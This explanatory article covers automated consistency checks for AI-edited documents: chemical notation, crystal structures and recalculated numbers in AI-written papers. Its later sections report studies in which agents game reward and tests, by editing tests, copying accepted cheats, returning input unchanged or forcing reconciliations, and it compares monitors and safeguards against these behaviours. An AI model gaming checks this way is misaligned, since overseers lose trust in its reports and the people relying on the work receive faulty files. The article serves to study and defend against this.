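Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, can be `CCO`, `OCC` or `C(O)C`, depending on which atom the writer starts with. If an agent converts a table of SMILES into another notation and back, `CCO` may come back as `OCC`. A program that compares characters would report an error, even though both strings describe ethanol.

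The program has to compare how the atoms connect, not just count them. `CCO` (ethanol) and `COC` (dimethyl ether) have the same atoms, connected differently.

The usual solution is a canonical form, a single standard text for each molecule. A program parses the notation into a network of atoms and bonds, numbers the atoms by a rule that ignores their original order, and writes them out in that order. If *c*(*x*) is the canonical form of *x*, a round trip passes when

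*c*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *c*(*x*)

The same program has to produce both canonical forms, since different programs use different rules. The form also has to include the marks that distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, or an agent can replace a drug with its mirror image and still pass the check. Models did well on molecule files in DELEGATE-52, so simply comparing characters could easily raise more false alarms than there are real errors.

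Crystal structures have a similar problem, because crystallographers can choose different unit cells for the same crystal. Switching cells means changing the cell dimensions, the atoms' coordinates and the labels of the reflections together. Clegg explains that if the coordinates and the cell don't match, the molecule comes out distorted even though the model still fits the measured intensities very well. An agent that converted only part of the file could make this mistake, and checking the bond lengths should reveal it.

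### Papers that AI agents write

Statcheck and GRIM use only the numbers printed in a paper. If the data are also available, a program can recalculate the results from them. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, November 2026) describes a tool that does this while an AI agent writes.

For each number, the agent also writes a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. The tool runs the recipe after every edit. If *r* is its result and *v* is the printed number with *d* decimal places, the number passes when

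|*r* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>

If the recipe gives 81.8421 and the agent has typed 84.8, the difference is far above the limit of 0.05. The recipe can't contain the printed number, and it must read data files that haven't changed since the session began, so the agent can't invent a data file to support its text.

To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Nguyen and Bagci had Claude models revise papers in response to AI reviews, then audited 300 of the numbers the models had added or changed. Two models independently judged the same 13 to be wrong. The recipes flagged 12 of these 13, but also 24 of 193 correct numbers. An earlier tool that searched the stored results for a matching value caught only one of the 13. Most of the new numbers came from new calculations, so there was often no stored value to match.

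In another test, the researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent can run the check if it chooses | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| A stronger model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the auditor's |
| The check runs after every edit and reports failures | 0 | 8.7 |
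| The check runs before every edit and blocks failures | 0 | 19.9 |

An optional check barely helped this model, while an automatic message worked as well as blocking the edit and took less than half as many turns. The automatic check still worked when the prompt told the model not to weaken the paper's main results. But every paper in this test started with correct recipes, so the check was bound to flag the planted errors. The zeros show that the model corrected nearly every number it was told about, not that its own recipes would always be right.

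AI reviewers were a poor substitute. When five numbers in a paper contradicted the rest of it, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When Claude Haiku or Sonnet reviewed the same unaltered paper twice, its two scores differed by more than that. Haiku's score didn't fall even when the researchers removed the experiments and every table. The quotation count probably overstates how many errors the reviewers noticed, because it includes reviews that only repeated a wrong number in their summary.

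The recipes also miss errors when the code is correct but measures something slightly different from what the agent's sentence describes. In one case the agent wrote that there were 14 data series, and its recipe counted 14 entries, but two of them were variants of others, so the correct number was 12.

Other errors involve no numbers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) tests AI reviewers with planted changes, such as replacing "performs comparably to prior methods" with "consistently surpasses all prior methods". This edit leaves every figure, unit and citation unchanged, and it would pass PatchWrite's gates. Comparing the text with an earlier draft would reveal the change, but a newly written paper has no earlier draft.

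Someone still has to judge whether the claims follow from the data. A paper can report every mean and *p*-value correctly but conclude that a treatment works because patients improved, even though nobody compared them with untreated patients. Some errors in crystallography also require judgment. Raymond and Girolami (2023) say in *Pathological crystal structures* that people can detect them only by combining knowledge of crystallography and chemistry.

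### Where redundancy comes from

The fields differ in what they give a program to work with.

| Document | Shared format | Data available | Quantities that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal structure | CIF | Reflection data, which major journals require | Thousands of measurements and a much smaller model |
| Psychology paper | Only where authors follow the standard style | Not needed for statcheck or GRIM | A test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a *p*-value, or a mean and a number of answers |
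| AI-written paper with recipes | A tag and a recipe for each number | The project's raw results | The printed number and the recalculated one |

Redundancy helps only if someone checks it. A chemist who reports a compound's exact mass also reports its formula, from which a program can calculate the expected mass. Yet Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, cites an automated analysis that found errors in about 30% of the mass values in more than 3,000 supporting files from one chemistry journal.

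It also matters whether the quantities come from independent records. Suppose an agent finds the chi-squared statistic of 5.00 reported with a *p*-value of .03. It can make the two agree by correcting *p* to .08, or by changing the statistic to 7.00, which gives *p* = .03. Statcheck accepts both changes. The second change is a plug, like the treasurer's "Sundries" entry, and can be detected only by checking the original data.

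The forgers of 2007 could edit a model easily but had no new measurements to go with it, so they reused old ones. Inventing measurements is now much easier. Reeves-McLaren reports getting language models to write code for manipulating X-ray diffraction data within minutes. The paper recommends requiring the instrument's raw files, which record details such as the beam energy, detector settings and time of collection. These details must agree with each other and with the instrument's state on that date. Requiring these files should make forgery harder, but the paper doesn't report any attempts to forge one, and an agent with access to a genuine file could copy its details.

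A researcher who delegates the analysis should keep the raw files out of the agent's control. Some CIFs already carry checksums, but someone who alters the data may also be able to recalculate the checksum.

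## Whether the checks hold when agents are rewarded for passing them

Most experiments so far have tested agents that were not trained to pass the check. For such agents, a perfect merge of the treasurer's category files is some evidence of a careful split, because few careless splits merge perfectly. If a developer trains an agent on thousands of merges and rewards only the perfect ones, the training reinforces whatever makes merging succeed, including splits the treasurer would reject. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits flaws in the grading to earn a passing score.

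Retrying can weaken a check even without training. Suppose an agent can't do a particular edit correctly, and each faulty attempt has a 5% chance of passing the check. If the agent gets one attempt, the treasurer gets a bad file marked as passed 5% of the time. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

### The baseline without training

DELEGATE-52 shows how models behave when no reward depends on the round trip. In the audit by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 judged nearly 94% of steps to be at least partial attempts. Models returned the file unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated content in only 3.0% of steps, and in 1.7% among the ten best models. Even in round trips that scored below 20, 82.3% of steps were judged to be attempts, so most of those low scores came from mistakes. GPT 5.4 was also one of the models in the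 experiment, and it judged only whether a model had tried.

The partial attempts inflate scores because a model can't make mistakes in operations it skips. Edits that combine more operations tend to score lower, so a model that carries out only one of five operations and later reverses it will probably score as if it had received an easier edit.

The audit can't tell us what the same models would do after training on the score, because the score favours doing less. In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times. The method then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

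*A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Here is an invented group of three attempts at a five-operation edit, with the round-trip score as the reward.

| Attempt | Round-trip score | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out all five operations, with some errors | 0.83 | −1.33 |
| Carries out one operation | 0.94 | +0.24 |
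| Returns the file unchanged | 1.00 | +1.09 |

Training would discourage the only attempt that did what the treasurer asked. Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on a carelessly designed reward could learn to leave documents unedited, or to keep a copy of the original to use when asked to reverse the edit.

### Training on round trips

Something like the kept copy appeared in image models years ago. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes CycleGAN, which was trained to turn aerial photographs into simple maps and back, and was rewarded for recovering the photograph. In 2017, researchers found that it often hid details of the photograph in the map, so it could restore the photograph without having learned the intended conversion.

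Later work on chemistry and translation has gone better. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, trained chemical language models with this reward:

*r* = log *p*(*x* | *y*) ÷ *L* + *αF*(*y*)

Here *x* is the original, *L* is its length and *y* is the output of the forward step. *p* is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to *x* after reading *y*. *F* is 1 if *y* passes a format check and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *α* high enough that an output in the wrong format should never score higher than one in the right format.

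Training raised the round-trip score much more than it improved the underlying work. The table shows how often one model, ChemDFM, gave exactly the right answer before and after training without labelled answers.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's products, then recover the ingredients | 54.7% | 82.1% |
| Predict a reaction's products | 55.9% | 60.1% |
| Work out the ingredients for a given product | 17.1% | 15.1% |

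The first two rows use different sets of reactions, so their gains of 27 and 4 points are only roughly comparable. In the third row, fewer answers were exactly right, but the average answer came closer to the right one. The model's written descriptions of molecules improved more clearly. Their overlap with reference descriptions rose from 0.286 to 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kong and colleagues also found that the model took the shortcut of returning its input, mainly when it worked out ingredients, a task where input and output use the same notation. On that task, the model got 32.3% of answers exactly right with the format check, which required several distinct, valid chemicals, and 15.7% without it. The check made almost no difference when the model turned descriptions into molecules, where a copied input would be in the wrong format. Most document edits resemble the ingredients task,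 since the input and output have the same format, such as a ledger.

Another side effect was that the model preferred safe answers. The reward is higher for outputs that the frozen copy can easily reverse, so a model may settle on a few reliable molecules when many would be valid. An agent trained this way to write reports might choose wording that is easy to reverse over wording that reads well.

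Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RTMol*, rewarded descriptions of molecules in a similar way, but gave no reward if the reconstructed molecule was chemically impossible. They trained the backward step on reference pairs rather than the model's own descriptions, which should make it harder for the two steps to develop a private code. On 100 test molecules, ChemDFM's share of exact round trips rose from 19% to 28%. The model also improved from 24% to 54% at building molecules from reference descriptions, but we can't attribute that gain to the round-trip reward because the model had trained directly on such pairs.

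The choice of similarity function can decide whether training works. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026), models translated English into another language and back. When the reward was a simple measure of overlap with the original English, the smaller model's translations moved closer to reference translations in all six languages, by 0.9 to 4.5 points out of 100. When the researchers tried BLEURT, a neural network that rates similarity, as the reward in one language, its score rose quickly while the translations got worse. The decline was detectable because the reference translations were not part of the reward.

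Training on examples that resemble the test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the word-problem experiment by Suau and colleagues, training on about 3,600 examples with the same operators and expression shapes as the test raised every open-weight model's score above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not been trained on them. Training on examples with different operators and vocabulary also improved every model, but not enough to match frontier models.

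### How often agents pass tests without doing the task

Researchers have measured reward hacking most carefully in programming, where they can build tasks that no honest solution passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so any pass broke the rules. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of problems from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short puzzles. Letting models resubmit after feedback raised the average cheating rate on a set of software projects from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the unaltered problems from 80% to 83%, so developers have a reason to allow resubmission.

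In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested newer models, with no further training, on short puzzles from the same benchmark. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all had instructions not to cheat.

| Situation | Share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
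| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The second row is most relevant to a treasurer who tells an agent which check its file must pass. A single sentence about how the system accepts work sharply increased cheating.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, which is a good reason to start a new session for each job. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

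These rates apply when honest work can't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The nearest equivalent in bookkeeping is a ledger that has to match a faulty bank statement. Some AccountingBench agents forced their reconciliations, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to code.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that agents can complete honestly. Every frontier agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for smaller models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, since an ordinary bug can have the same result. In either case, someone who relies on the visible tests instead of rereading the work will miss the fault.

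### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Laban and colleagues propose rewarding preservation and instruction-following together. In the three-attempt example, we could do this by multiplying each score by the share of operations carried out. The rewards would then be 0.83, 0.19 and 0, so only the full attempt would beat the average. Laban and colleagues didn't test their proposal, and the closest evidence is the format check in the chemistry experiment.

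It is hard to measure whether the agent followed the instruction. For a split by category, a program can check that each line's category matches the name of its file. A request to make a report clearer would need a model as judge, and BLEURT illustrates the risk of rewarding one model for high scores from another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes reward hacking through self-praise, and bases part of its reward on a rule-based program that a judge's biases can't affect.

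Keeping some tests hidden has better support. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered success on the ordinary problems. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't try it. The stronger argument for hidden measures is that they show when the visible score has become misleading, as the reference translations did. The treasurer could tell the agent to keep every entry balanced, then compare the result with the old ledger without telling the agent. This works less well if the agent can keep retrying until it passes the hidden comparison.

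A separate checker can catch cheating without preventing it. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied the idea. Detection gets harder as the work gets larger. AI monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short puzzles, but 42% to 65% on software projects. Simple programs can help catch specific shortcuts. Suau and colleagues used a filter to stop models from copying mathematical notation into word problems. It rejected 80% of the smallest model's outputs and essentially none from the frontier models.

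Preventing the agent from altering records helps, but only against tampering. Making the tests read-only reduced cheating while preserving performance on ordinary problems. The reduction was especially large for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by changing the tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways. Similarly, an agent that can't alter a bank statement can still adjust the ledger to fit it.

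Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail takes little effort and has some of the best evidence behind it. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On the short puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. But Vaid's agents could also stop, and nearly all of those that saw an accepted cheat did not use that option. The treasurer should tell the agent that an unexplained difference of 10 is an acceptable result, and keep old forced reconciliations out of its folder.

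### How people respond to passes and alarms

*SpecBench* argues that once agents produce more code than anyone can review, oversight depends entirely on the automated tests. None of the experiments above measured whether people read less after a file passes, but there are hints that they might. In the study of 52 users that Oksanen describes, back-translations made people more confident in translations that were no better. The crystallographers' union also blames some published mistakes on blind trust in its own checking program.

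Training an agent on a check could make that trust more costly. Suppose a check flags 18 of every 20 bad files and wrongly flags about 5% of good ones. A developer then trains the agent against it, which removes most of the errors the check can detect and adds a few that it can't. These figures are invented:

| Out of 100 files | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad files | 20 | 5 |
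| Bad files that fail the check | 18 | 1 |
| Good files that fail the check | 4 | 5 |
| Bad files that pass | 2 | 4 |

The agent has improved a great deal, but a treasurer who reads only the files that fail the check now receives twice as many undetected bad files. The alarms are also less useful, since only one in six is real after training, compared with 18 of 22 before. Someone who investigates five false alarms for each real one may start dismissing them all. High rates of false alarms occur in practice. In the audit of AI-written papers, two-thirds of the numbers the recipes flagged were correct.

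The treasurer would do better to also read some of the files that passed, chosen at random. Reading ten of the 94 files that passed after training would give about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the four bad ones. Over five such batches, the chance rises to about 90%. Both figures assume the treasurer recognises a bad file on reading it.
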